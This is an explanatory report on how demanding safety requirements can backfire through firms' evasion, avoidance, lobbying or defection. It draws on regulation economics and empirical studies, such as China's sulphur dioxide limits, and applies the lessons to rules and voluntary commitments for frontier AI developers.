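# When demanding safety requirements backfire: what regulation research shows and what it implies for AI

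## What does it mean for a safety requirement to backfire?

A safety requirement is a demand that a company, or sometimes a government, do something to limit the harm its activities might cause. Some requirements are laws backed by fines, such as a limit on what a factory may emit. Others are voluntary, such as an industry pledge or a treaty that a country can decline to sign. Demanding more does not automatically bring more safety, because firms choose how to respond. They can cheat, find a legal way around the requirement, fight it in court or in the legislature, or withdraw from the arrangement. Economists and political scientists have studied these responses for decades in pollution control, workplace safety, vehicle standards, wage law and international treaties. The same issue now arises with companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where people who agree that precautions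 are necessary disagree sharply about how much to demand.

### Stringency

Stringency is how much a rule requires, which can be measured by how much behaviour must change or by the cost of complying. Stewart combines the two in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*, a literature review for the US National Academies. He defines a regulation as stringent to the degree that firms must change their products or processes to comply and bear a burden in doing so. By this definition, a limit that every factory already meets has almost no stringency, even if it sounds severe.

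How much a rule requires is separate from how hard the state enforces it, but laws combine the two in ways that make it hard to rank them by strictness. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares California's 2025 law on advanced AI with a New York bill that was then awaiting the governor's signature. The New York bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, while California capped fines at $1 million per violation. The New York bill also barred the release of models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a standard that California's law did not include. But California required things that the New York bill left out, including public reports on new models and protection for employees who report dangers, so a company could reasonably call either one stricter.

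### Backfire and shortfall

A hypothetical example helps distinguish two outcomes that are easy to confuse. Suppose ten factories each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year. A mild limit of 80 tonnes is cheap to meet, and all ten comply. A strict limit of 40 tonnes requires expensive equipment, so some factories install it and the rest keep emitting 100 tonnes.

| Rule | Factories that comply | Total emissions (tonnes a year) |
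|---|---|---|
| No limit | none | 1,000 |
| Mild limit (80 tonnes) | 10 | 800 |
| Strict limit (40 tonnes) | 6 | 640 |
| Strict limit (40 tonnes) | 3 | 820 |

With six factories complying, the strict limit has produced a shortfall. Fewer firms meet the stricter demand, or they meet it only in part, but it still yields more safety than the milder one would. With three complying, the strict limit has backfired, because it yields less safety than the milder one would have. The air is still cleaner than it would be with no limit, but both terms compare the strict limit only with the milder one.

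The mild limit removes 20 tonnes from each of ten factories, or 200 in all. The strict limit removes 60 tonnes from each factory that obeys it, so it removes more in total if at least four of the ten obey. A drop in compliance after a rule tightens, which critics of strict rules usually point to, is therefore weak evidence of backfire until someone has compared the total tonnes removed under each rule.

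Small changes in the assumptions change the result. Suppose three factories obey the strict limit and the other seven, instead of ignoring it, cut to 80 tonnes each to protect their reputations. The total falls to 680 tonnes, and the backfire becomes a shortfall. Or suppose only eight factories would have obeyed the mild limit, leaving emissions at 840 tonnes. The strict limit then does better, at 820, even if three factories comply and seven ignore it. If a court strikes down the strict limit and nothing replaces it, emissions return to 1,000 tonnes.

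The case also assumes that harm adds up tonne by tonne, which isn't true of some hazards. If a single careless laboratory can release a dangerous pathogen, the number of laboratories that stay outside the rule may matter more than how careful the others have become.

### What a firm can do

A firm that faces a new requirement has roughly six options, and a large firm may use several at once.

- It can comply, by changing its product or process until it meets the rule.
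- It can comply in part. In May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish policies for managing severe risks from their AI models, and four more joined later. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates such models. A later list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published nothing of the kind. IBM had gone partway: it summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks.
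- It can evade. Evasion is breaking a rule and hiding it, for example by falsifying measurements.
- It can avoid. Avoidance is lawfully arranging matters so that the rule does not apply, or so that the firm meets it only on paper. Moving a plant to a place with laxer rules counts as avoidance.
- It can lobby or sue, and so try to weaken, delay or strike down the rule itself.
- It can defect. Defection is leaving, or refusing to join, a voluntary standard, pledge or treaty.

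Stewart calls innovation aimed at avoiding a regulation "circumventive innovation", which is most likely when the regulation's scope is narrow enough for firms to work around. Many AI rules, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford policy brief, that a developer could build several models below such a threshold and combine their outputs. They call this "strategic evasion", but if the law permits it, it is avoidance in the sense used here. The line between illegal evasion and legal avoidance can be hard to draw in practice. Slemrod (2007), writing about American taxpayers, called it blurry.

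Lobbying can change how strict a rule is before anyone has to obey it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which analyzes the bill for legislators, reports that the sponsors made concessions to address opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Several trade associations had opposed the bill or demanded amendments, while one AI developer, Anthropic, supported it.

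The choice between these options depends heavily on their costs. The cost of a violation includes the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty if caught.

### Why the question is hard to study

A clean test would randomly assign similar factories to a mild or a strict limit and then measure their emissions. Governments almost never do this. They tighten rules for reasons that are themselves related to emissions, so it is hard to tell what effect the stricter limit had.

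Millimet and Roy (2011), in *Three New Empirical Tests of the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, examined the problem for one kind of avoidance. This hypothesis holds that polluting companies shift production to places with weaker environmental rules. Early studies compared places at a single moment and typically found no meaningful sign of it. But a state with little polluting industry has little reason to pass strict rules, and a state that attracts a lot of it may tighten its rules in response. Strict rules and polluting industry then occur together, even if the rules are driving industry away. More investment can also strengthen the industry groups that lobby for weaker rules. States also differ in tax breaks, infrastructure and corruption, which researchers may not observe.

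Millimet and Roy used data on foreign investment in 48 American states between 1977 and 1994 and corrected for these problems with three different statistical methods. They consistently found that stricter regulation reduced foreign investment in pollution-intensive industries, and that the estimated effect was larger after the correction. Simple comparisons may therefore understate how strongly firms react. The methods rely on assumptions about the statistical errors, because no convincing natural experiment was available. The study also measured only where money was invested, and a state can lose investment and still end up with cleaner air. The result is therefore evidence that firms avoid strict regulation, but it leaves open whether any rule backfired.

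Stringency itself is hard to measure. Brunel and Levinson (2016), in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, identify four obstacles that better data collection alone will not remove. Rules have many dimensions, so no single number captures them. Cause runs in both directions, as with the American states. The mix of industries also affects spending, so a region full of paper mills will spend heavily on pollution control even under lax rules. Finally, regulators often hold new plants to tougher standards than old ones, so two regions with identical laws can face different costs if their plants differ in age.

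Evasion is hard to measure because people who break rules hide it. Slemrod asks, "Would you answer survey questions about tax evasion honestly?" Official records can also be wrong. If the seven non-compliers in the invented case had falsified their readings, the regulator's records would have shown 400 tonnes, an apparent success, when the true figure was 820. Researchers therefore need a measurement that the firm does not control. With AI companies, it is sometimes unclear what would count as a breach. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve developers' published policies, found many commitments too vague to determine whether the company had kept them.

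Companies have a reason to call any costly rule impossible. American companies predicted bankruptcy when regulators pushed them towards scrubbers, devices that clean exhaust gases. The scrubbers turned out to be fairly cheap, according to *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank. Sometimes, though, the objection is sound. Guha and colleagues noted in 2023 that one proposal in the US Senate referred to watermarks, hidden marks of AI origin, which might not yet have been feasible for text. They also warned that legislators depend on a small number of self-interested companies for what they know about AI risks, and that companies which favour licensing may hope it will keep competitors out. Neither an industry's protest nor its approval is enough to establish what a rule would cost, so somebody has to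 check the engineering.

### Who makes demands of AI developers

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's bill uses a more precise definition. According to the California committee's analysis, a frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill places its heaviest duties on frontier developers that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

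Legislatures are the most obvious source of demands. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to do what they have published, but it doesn't set a particular safety standard. Congress has passed nothing comparable, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that go much further. One, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

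The White House has sought voluntary commitments. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord on independent audits and internal controls that President Trump described as "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any means of enforcing the accord. In December the companies agreed to have an external auditor by 31 December and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

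Developers also set requirements for themselves through safety frameworks, which are published policies on which risks they test for and which safeguards they will apply. At least twelve companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks. The frameworks deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their core as the if-then commitment, which is a promise to apply a stated safeguard, or to pause, if a model reaches a stated capability. Each company therefore decides how strict its own rule is. In California, a large developer that writes a demanding framework is now legally required to follow it.

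Campaign groups press for more safety requirements. Some work through legislation, as Encode Justice did when it co-sponsored the California bill, and others call for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Under treaty proposals, countries would agree on common limits and impose them on the companies within their borders, though any country could refuse to join.

People disagree about how ambitious these demands should be, partly because they disagree about the danger. Someone who expects a catastrophe will accept burdens that someone who doubts it will not. They also disagree about how companies and governments would react. CERRE's *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026), from a think tank in Brussels, describes failure in both directions. Rules that are too weak can impose costs without changing what firms do, and rules that are too strict can deter investment or drive firms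 out of the market. Guha and colleagues feared that licensing, though meant to protect the public, could make it less safe by burdening smaller developers and impeding useful safety research. AEI considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, sees no way to reduce the risks without robust legal liability and regulation.

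There is some evidence that companies could promise more than they do now. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calculated that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54% on the study's scale, triple the median. The score grades documents, and a company can write a good document and ignore it. Still, at least one developer has been willing to commit to each of those practices in writing. Beyond those practices, proposals that would reduce risk more tend to be harder to get adopted, and whether demanding them backfires depends on how developers would respond.

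## Why might a stricter rule produce less safety?

In the standard economic account, firms treat the fine for breaking a rule as one more cost of doing business. The economist Gary Becker proposed this view of crime in 1968, and others later applied it to regulation. Heyes (1998) gives the basic condition for compliance in *Making Things Stick*, a survey of research on environmental enforcement. A firm that cares only about profit and doesn't mind risk will comply if complying costs no more than the expected penalty. Suppose inspectors catch one violation in ten and the fine is $1 million. The expected penalty is then $100,000, so a firm that can comply for $80,000 will do so, while one that would have to spend $150,000 will risk the fine.

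Complying costs some firms more than others, so some comply with a rule and others don't. More inspections or higher fines bring more firms into compliance. A stricter standard reduces the number that comply, because it raises every firm's cost of complying while the expected penalty stays the same. The regulator gets more safety from each firm that still complies, but loses the safety measures that the others would have taken under a milder standard.

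### A worked example

Suppose a regulator sets a safety standard s, where 0 means no precautions and higher numbers mean more of them. Meeting the standard costs a firm k × s², so each further step costs more than the last. The value of k is higher for firms that find safety more expensive, and is spread evenly from 0 to 4 across the industry. The expected penalty is 1 for any violation, however small. A firm that violates the standard therefore takes no precautions, because falling just short would bring the same penalty.

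A firm complies if k × s² is at most 1, or equivalently if k is at most 1/s². At a standard of 0.5, that limit is 4, so every firm complies. Above 0.5, the share of firms that comply is 1/(4s²). Average safety is that share multiplied by the standard, or 1/(4s), which falls as the standard rises.

| Standard | Share complying (expected penalty 1) | Average safety | Share complying (expected penalty 2) | Average safety |
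|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.25 | 100% | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 0.35 | 100% | 0.71 |
| 1.00 | 25% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 6% | 0.13 | 13% | 0.25 |

With an expected penalty of 1, average safety peaks at a standard of 0.5. Doubling the standard to 1 backfires, halving average safety to the level that a standard of 0.25 would have achieved. Doubling the expected penalty moves the peak only to about 0.71, because costs rise with the square of the standard. To get everyone to meet a standard twice as strict, a regulator needs four times the expected penalty.

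W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser studied this problem in *Optimal Standards with Incomplete Enforcement* (1979). *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000), a later survey, calls it the classic paper on firms that jump from compliance to non-compliance. According to *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* (Jones 1989), Viscusi and Zeckhauser advised that an agency without the resources to enforce a standard fully should usually choose a milder one than it would if it could make everyone comply.

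This result depends on how the cost of compliance rises with the standard, though. If meeting the standard costs k × s instead of k × s², the share of firms complying is inversely proportional to the standard once it exceeds 0.25, so average safety stays at 0.25 however much further the standard rises.

The effect of a stricter rule also depends on how much costs vary between firms. Suppose that costs are still k × s², but half the firms have a k of 0.25 and the other half a k of 4. Every firm complies with a standard of 0.5. At 0.6 the high-cost half stops complying, and average safety falls to 0.3. The low-cost half, however, will comply with any standard up to 2, where average safety reaches 1, twice the best that the regulator could get with every firm complying. A regulator who tried 0.6, saw compliance collapse and retreated would never find this out. So even with a flat penalty, a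 rule that backfires at one level of strictness may still improve safety at a higher one.

### Penalties that grow with the violation

Jones replied to Viscusi and Zeckhauser that their case for restraint depends on how the penalty is set. They had assumed the same lump sum for every violation. Many penalties instead increase the further a firm falls short of the standard, which changes how a reluctant firm responds.

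Suppose the expected penalty equals the shortfall. A firm that takes precautions of amount a, against a standard of s, pays k × a² for them and expects to pay s − a in penalties. Each extra unit of precaution saves 1 in penalties and costs 2 × k × a, so the firm adds precautions until a reaches 1/(2k), or until it meets the standard if that comes first. Because 1/(2k) doesn't depend on s, raising the standard doesn't change how much non-compliant firms do, and it leads at least some of the firms that were complying to do more. No firm does less, so the stricter rule doesn't backfire in this case.

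With the original spread of costs, from 0 to 4, raising the standard from 0.5 to 1 cuts the share of firms in full compliance from 25% to 12.5%. But average safety rises from 0.30 to 0.38, so the stricter rule produces a shortfall rather than backfire.

Heyes explains that once a firm has decided to violate a rule, the size of the violation depends on how quickly the penalty rises as the violation grows, not on the penalty's overall size. Economists call this marginal deterrence. A penalty on each unit of excess pollution works much like a tax on pollution.

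Whether a flat or graded penalty produces more safety depends on how strict the standard is. In the example, a standard of 0.5 produces average safety of 0.50 under the flat penalty and only 0.30 under the graded one, because the flat penalty pushes reluctant firms all the way to the standard. At a standard of 1, the averages are 0.25 under the flat penalty and 0.38 under the graded one. A regulator who is confident about what firms can afford might prefer the flat penalty, while one who wants to set a high standard without knowing firms' costs should prefer the graded one.

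Later models differ on how a poorly funded agency should set its standard. In Neilson and Kim's *A Standard-Setting Agency and Environmental Enforcement*, the agency chooses both the standard and how to enforce it. If its budget is small enough, it sets the strictest possible standard and then minimises non-compliance, which is nearly the opposite of what Viscusi and Zeckhauser advise.

Even under a graded penalty, a stricter standard can backfire if firms can fight the penalty. Heyes describes a 1989 model by Kambhu in which a firm can pay lawyers to reduce the share of a fine that it pays. In that model, relaxing the standard improves the performance of firms that violate it, and tightening it can worsen their performance. A stricter standard raises the potential fine, which makes lawyers a better investment. Once they have cut the fine, each unit of precaution saves the firm less money,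 so it takes fewer precautions. For example, suppose the firm in the middle of the range, with a k of 2, can halve any penalty by hiring a legal team for 0.3. At a standard of 0.5, the lawyers aren't worth their fee, and the firm takes precautions of 0.25. At a standard of 1, it hires them and cuts its precautions to 0.125.

### Why larger fines may not cure the problem

A higher expected penalty may let a regulator demand more. Raising fines costs less on paper than adding inspections, but it won't necessarily make everyone comply. The expected penalty also depends on the chance of being caught, which can fall as the fine goes up.

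Firms can spend money to avoid being caught. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, shows that when offenders can do this, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. (Malik calls this spending avoidance, but this report calls it evasion when it hides a breach.) Heyes gives examples from American pollution control. Inspectors often had to start outside the perimeter fence, using remote sensors, so a firm could make itself harder to inspect by buying more land. It could also set up clean but useless areas of a plant for inspectors to sample. In Heyes's model, more frequent inspections or harsher penalties can leave the environment worse off because they push firms towards plants that are harder to inspect. More thorough inspections have the opposite effect.

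Higher penalties may also make courts less likely to convict. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argues that this happens where conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. If doubling a fine from $1 million to $2 million cuts the chance of conviction from 60% to 25%, the expected penalty drops from $600,000 to $500,000. Andreoni concludes that imposing the maximum penalty for every offence could encourage crime, and that fines should rise with the severity of the offence.

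A firm also can't pay more than it owns. Heyes notes that this matters most for small firms, and for industries where accidents are rare but catastrophic. Large firms can exploit the same limit by moving their riskiest work into subsidiaries with few assets, though a court may hold the parent company responsible.

Heavy fines can also discourage honesty. If the penalty for an oil spill is severe enough, a tanker captain may sail on and hope that nobody traces the oil, which delays the clean-up. Leniency for firms that confess is a natural response, but *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that discounts for self-reporting or for having a compliance programme can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable. The paper also finds that managers' pay contracts often undermine penalties on the company or on the managers themselves.

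Fines can still be useful. These results mostly show what can happen, and we need field evidence to learn how often it does.

### The Harrington paradox

In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington observed that American firms complied with pollution rules most of the time. This is now called the Harrington paradox, because many firms would hardly comply at all if they weighed only official fines. In Connecticut, according to figures that Heyes takes from Harrington, regulators issued notices for about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 cases. The penalties averaged $221, so the total came to less than $6 per recorded violation.

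Inaccurate records may explain part of the puzzle. A 1979 government study found that only 3% of the sources officially listed as meeting air pollution limits actually met them. Another early study estimated that 65% of sources violated their limits, but were in violation only 11% of the time. Compliance was inconsistent, but still far better than a $6 penalty would explain.

Heyes reviews several explanations. Managers may overestimate their chances of being caught, although there is no good survey evidence that they do. Some companies may care about the environment for its own sake, although competitors that don't could drive them out of the market. Reputation is a stronger explanation. One study he cites estimated that 86% of the cost of an environmental prosecution in the United States came from damage to the firm's reputation.

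Harrington's own explanation relies on repeated dealings between firm and regulator. The regulator keeps two lists. When it catches a firm on the good list in a violation, it forgives the firm but moves it to the bad list, where the next violation brings the maximum fine. A firm on the bad list has reason to comply both to avoid the fine and to earn back lenient treatment. The threat can work even if the regulator almost never fines anyone. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) objects that this result depends heavily on firms being identical and their costs being known. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model in a laboratory and found that compliance changed less sharply than predicted.

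Another explanation, from Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory dealing*, is that the regulator tolerates violations in one area in return for compliance in another. Suppose a firm faces two rules that cost 15 each to meet, and the largest possible fine is 10 per violation. The firm will break both rules and pay 20. If the regulator offers to overlook one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm will accept because it then pays only 15. The offer would be a mistake if the rules cost the firm less than 10 each to meet, because it would have met both anyway.

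In both models, the regulator gets more compliance by leaving some violations unpunished. Requiring it to punish every violation could therefore reduce compliance, as could citizen lawsuits against firms it had deliberately spared.

The paradox is a reason not to predict AI companies' behaviour from statutory fines alone. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the large developers that bear the law's heaviest duties. The fine alone would give such a company little reason to take an expensive precaution, but customers, investors and the prospect of harsher laws may matter more.

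### When one AI company builds on another's work

AI products often pass through several companies. One trains a general-purpose model, and another adapts it for hospitals or law firms. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the upstream developer, the downstream specialist, or both. In their model, the developer invests first, the specialist then adds to its work, and they share the revenue.

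Laufer and colleagues begin with a simple version in which the two companies can improve only safety. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream company to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49, slightly below the current level of 0.5. The upstream developer knows that its partner must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it can stop investing in safety altogether. The downstream company then does all the safety work, because it still earns a tiny profit that way and would otherwise earn none. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, while the upstream developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375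 lowers it by almost a quarter.

Laufer and colleagues define backfire by comparison with no regulation. Their example also fits the definition used here, because a milder floor of 0.3 would have left safety at 0.5. In this case, however, the remedy is a stricter rule. In their model, backfire never occurs when the floor is above the unregulated level, or when the regulator targets only the upstream developer.

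Regulating both companies can make both better off. If the upstream developer must reach 0.5 and the downstream company must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. An informal agreement would not achieve this, because the downstream company moves last and would gain by investing less than it had agreed to, which the rule prevents.

The fuller version lets companies invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule on the downstream company backfires whenever costs are quadratic and the unregulated market rewards some investment in both. In their simulations, the effect persisted even when the companies could negotiate how to share revenue.

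Several assumptions limit what this implies for real laws. The paper assumes that both companies either obey the rule or abandon the product, that customers pay more for safer products, and that a regulator can measure safety as a single number. It also assumes that the downstream company can't undo the safety work done upstream, although, according to the paper, adapting a model sometimes does undo it. The main results also cover only one company at each stage, with no competitors.

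### Racing for a prize

Another group of models centres on competition. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing towards a very large prize. At each step, a team can take precautions, which take money and time, or skip them and move faster. A team that wins after skipping precautions may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. Over time, teams copy the strategies that have brought the largest gains.

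When skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, teams choose safety without any regulation if the risk of a setback is above about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they would do better collectively if everyone were careful, but each is tempted to rush. Below 33%, rushing is also best for the teams collectively, because the extra speed outweighs the occasional setback.

Han and colleagues find that punishing all risk-taking helps in the middle range but can do harm at low risk, where it suppresses innovation that the model counts as beneficial. They call this over-regulation. The punished teams do become safer, so this is not backfire. The result also depends on who bears the harm. In the model, a setback harms only the team that took the risk. If it also did outsiders harm equal to the value of the prize, the same arithmetic would lower the 33% threshold to about 17%. For a catastrophe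 that harmed millions of people, the threshold would be close to zero.

The proposed alternative is a voluntary pledge with penalties for breaking it. Teams that refuse to sign face no punishment, but teams willing to sign take precautions only when their rival has signed too, so a team that refuses races against an opponent who is also rushing. In the model, this arrangement preserves risk-taking where the risk is low and increases safety in the middle range, compared with punishment alone. It works whether the other team or an outside institution imposes the penalty. But the model assumes that every breach is noticed, and even then some teams sign and cheat where punishment is weak. The White House accord of September 2026 came with no announced means of enforcement, so it lacks the penalty that produces most of the pledge's effect in the model.

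*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews this research and criticises it for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and leaving out the social context of AI development. Companies can also cooperate, for example by sharing safety tests, and a rule might then have quite different effects.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar race on people. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe option that increased their own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The 60% and 90% groups did not differ significantly in how safely they behaved, although the basic enforcement model predicts that the 90% group would be noticeably more careful. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't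 predict their choices either.

Their rival's actions mattered more. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. These patterns come from unplanned, exploratory analysis, and companies with lawyers and shareholders may behave differently from players in a short game. Still, they suggest that a penalty on one developer may achieve little while its rivals remain free to rush.

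## Do firms cheat or work around rules more when standards tighten?

Economists have tested whether tighter standards lead more firms to break the rules. They compare what firms report with measurements the firms don't control, such as satellite readings of the air near power plants, a trading partner's customs records, drivers' fuel purchases and reports from undercover shoppers. These studies mostly find that firms cheat or work around rules more when compliance costs more. There is much less evidence that a milder rule would have achieved more.

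### Sulphur dioxide from Chinese power plants

In July 2014, China lowered the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal-fired power plants from 400 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas to 200 in most of the country and 50 in "key regions". These were populous, heavily polluted areas, mainly around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Pearl River Delta. So from the same day, some plants faced a mild version of the rule and others a strict one, much like the hypothetical factories with limits of 80 and 40 tonnes.

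*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compares two records of sulphur dioxide after the standards tightened. One came from monitors in the plants' chimneys, which sent hourly readings to public websites, and the other from a NASA satellite. Because the satellite picks up sulphur dioxide from every source in an area, the comparison covers only 35 relatively isolated plants, each accounting for at least half of the power plant capacity within 35 kilometres.

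| | Ordinary regions | Key regions |
|---|---|---|
| New limit (previously 400 mg/m³) | 200 | 50 |
| Change in concentration reported by plants | −28% | −40% |
| Change in satellite reading | −19% | about zero |

The paper gives the reported falls as 32.5% and 51%, and the satellite-measured fall as 20.8%. Those figures are differences in logarithms, which overstate large falls, so the table shows them as ordinary percentages.

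Satellite readings should fall by less than chimney readings even if every plant reports honestly, because other sources nearby keep emitting. In ordinary regions, satellite readings fell roughly two-thirds as much as reported chimney readings. At the same ratio, satellite readings in key regions would have fallen by about 28%, but they did not fall.

Falsified readings are one plausible explanation. Chimney monitors sometimes recorded no data for weeks while plants reported problems with their pollution controls. After these gaps, plants in key regions reported much better compliance than before, while reported compliance in ordinary regions changed little. Penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than penalties for exceeding the limit, so plants that expected to exceed it had an incentive to falsify their readings. But plants might instead have shifted production to dirtier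 units that had no monitors. Karplus and colleagues also checked whether other factories nearby had started polluting more, and found no sign of it.

The evidence from key regions is thin. Only 190 of the 901 monthly observations came from there, equivalent to about six plants reporting every month. The 95% confidence interval for the satellite estimate runs from a fall of 17% to a rise of 22%, so the true fall could have been nearly as large as in ordinary regions. The reported fall of 40% is even less certain, with an interval from 4% to 62%. In simple averages for the wider group of plants, satellite readings fell by 19% in key regions and 16% in ordinary ones. The estimate near zero appears only among isolated plants, after adjustments for weather, season and year-to-year changes around each plant.

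Many plants in key regions also openly reported missing the new limit, so even if plants were falsifying their data, many did not make themselves look compliant. Their readings met the old limit essentially all the time before the deadline, but met the new one only about half the time afterwards, and nearly half the plants still had not complied by June 2016.

The satellite figures don't establish that the stricter limit backfired. The air seems to have become cleaner only under the milder limit, but the government didn't assign the limits at random. Before the deadline, plants in key regions had reported an average of only 89 milligrams, compared with 170 elsewhere. The milder limit of 200 would have required little of most plants in key regions, so even if the strict limit achieved nothing there, the milder one might have done no better.

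### Missing imports

Tariffs vary by product, so researchers can use them to study how evasion changes as the cost of obeying rises, although tariffs aren't safety rules. *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2003) compared the value of goods that Hong Kong recorded as exports to China with the value that China recorded as imports from Hong Kong. Without evasion or error, the two should match. Across 1,663 products in 1998, the gap was about 3% larger for each additional percentage point of Chinese tax.

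Importers mostly evaded taxes by undervaluing goods or by labelling them as similar products with lower rates. In 1996, tax rates within narrow furniture categories differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64% larger for the items with the highest rates than for those with the lowest. After China introduced a uniform rate for furniture in 1997, that 64% difference shrank to about 3%. Most of the problem in that case came from taxing similar goods differently, which made it easy for importers to mislabel them.

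At low tax rates, a higher tax had little effect on evasion. Above the median rate of 34%, evasion climbed sharply, then levelled off at the highest rates. Fisman and Wei suggest that evasion may carry a fixed cost, such as a penalty that doesn't depend on the amount evaded, so evading becomes worthwhile only once the tax is high enough. This resembles the earlier model with a flat fine.

This study comes closest to showing that a stricter demand can defeat its own purpose, if the purpose is to raise revenue. The average tax was 36%. Raising it to 37% increases the tax on each declared dollar by 2.8%, but the value that importers declare falls by about 3%, so the government collects slightly less. Revenue peaks at a tax of about 33%. This conclusion is fragile because some of the paper's estimates put the effect of each percentage point at 2.4% instead of 3%, which would move the peak to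 about 41%, above the average tax. Genuine imports may also shrink when taxes rise, which would lower the peak again.

The data are noisy as well. Goods passing through Hong Kong from elsewhere amounted to more than five times its direct exports, and Chinese customs officers sometimes confused the two. On average, China recorded more imports than Hong Kong recorded exports, which evasion can't explain. Fisman and Wei argue that this confusion shouldn't bias the result, because the same tax applied to both kinds of goods. But Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei later found in *Offshoring Tariff Evasion* (2005) that goods with higher tariffs were more likely to travel through Hong Kong, even though this brought no legal tax advantage. Confusion would then inflate China's recorded imports most for heavily taxed goods, so the original estimate may be too low.

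Comparing products at a single moment also can't rule out that highly taxed goods might be easier to smuggle. Fisman and Wei therefore looked at changes between 1997 and 1998 and found a similar, slightly smaller effect. But China was cutting tariffs in those years, by an average of 5.6 percentage points in the sample. The test therefore shows that evasion fell when tariffs fell, and we can only assume that raising them would have the opposite effect.

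### Employers who pay less than the minimum wage

American states raised their minimum wages by very different amounts in the 2010s, and some didn't raise them at all. Clemens and Strain (2022), in *Understanding “Wage Theft”*, used a national household survey to see whether more workers reported illegally low pay after an increase. For each dollar added to the minimum wage, the average hourly pay of workers aged 16 to 25 rose by 29 cents, and underpayment rose by 3.6 cents. (The average gain is below a dollar because many young workers already earned more than the new minimum.) Across age groups, the extra underpayment equaled 12% to 17% of the wage gains.

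This is a case of shortfall, because some employers ignored the higher minimum but employed workers still gained on average. An underpaid worker's pay hasn't necessarily fallen. Someone who earned $8 an hour before the minimum rose from $8 to $9, and still earns $8, is now underpaid by a dollar an hour but is no worse off than before. The estimates leave out people who lost or couldn't find jobs because of the increase, so they don't show whether low-paid workers as a whole would have done better with a smaller rise.

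In states that passed large minimum wage increases, the share of young workers reporting illegally low pay rose by about 7 percentage points compared with states that made no change. Smaller new increases had a smaller effect, and compliance began to improve after a few years in the states that passed them, but not in states with large increases. States that automatically raised their minimum wage with inflation saw no detectable rise in underpayment, even though their total increase over the decade was similar to that in the states with small new increases. Employers in the inflation-linked states had known for years that increases were coming and could plan for them. The speed and predictability of a tightening may therefore matter as well as its size.

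More surprisingly, underpayment rose most in states with relatively strong enforcement. Clemens and Strain suggest this happened because enforcement often depends on workers' complaints. If the minimum wage rises above what an employer is willing to pay, a worker may prefer an illegally paid job to no job and stop complaining. Losing those complaints would weaken enforcement most in states where it had worked well. If this is right, a tighter rule can weaken its own enforcement by giving the people it protects a reason not to report violations.

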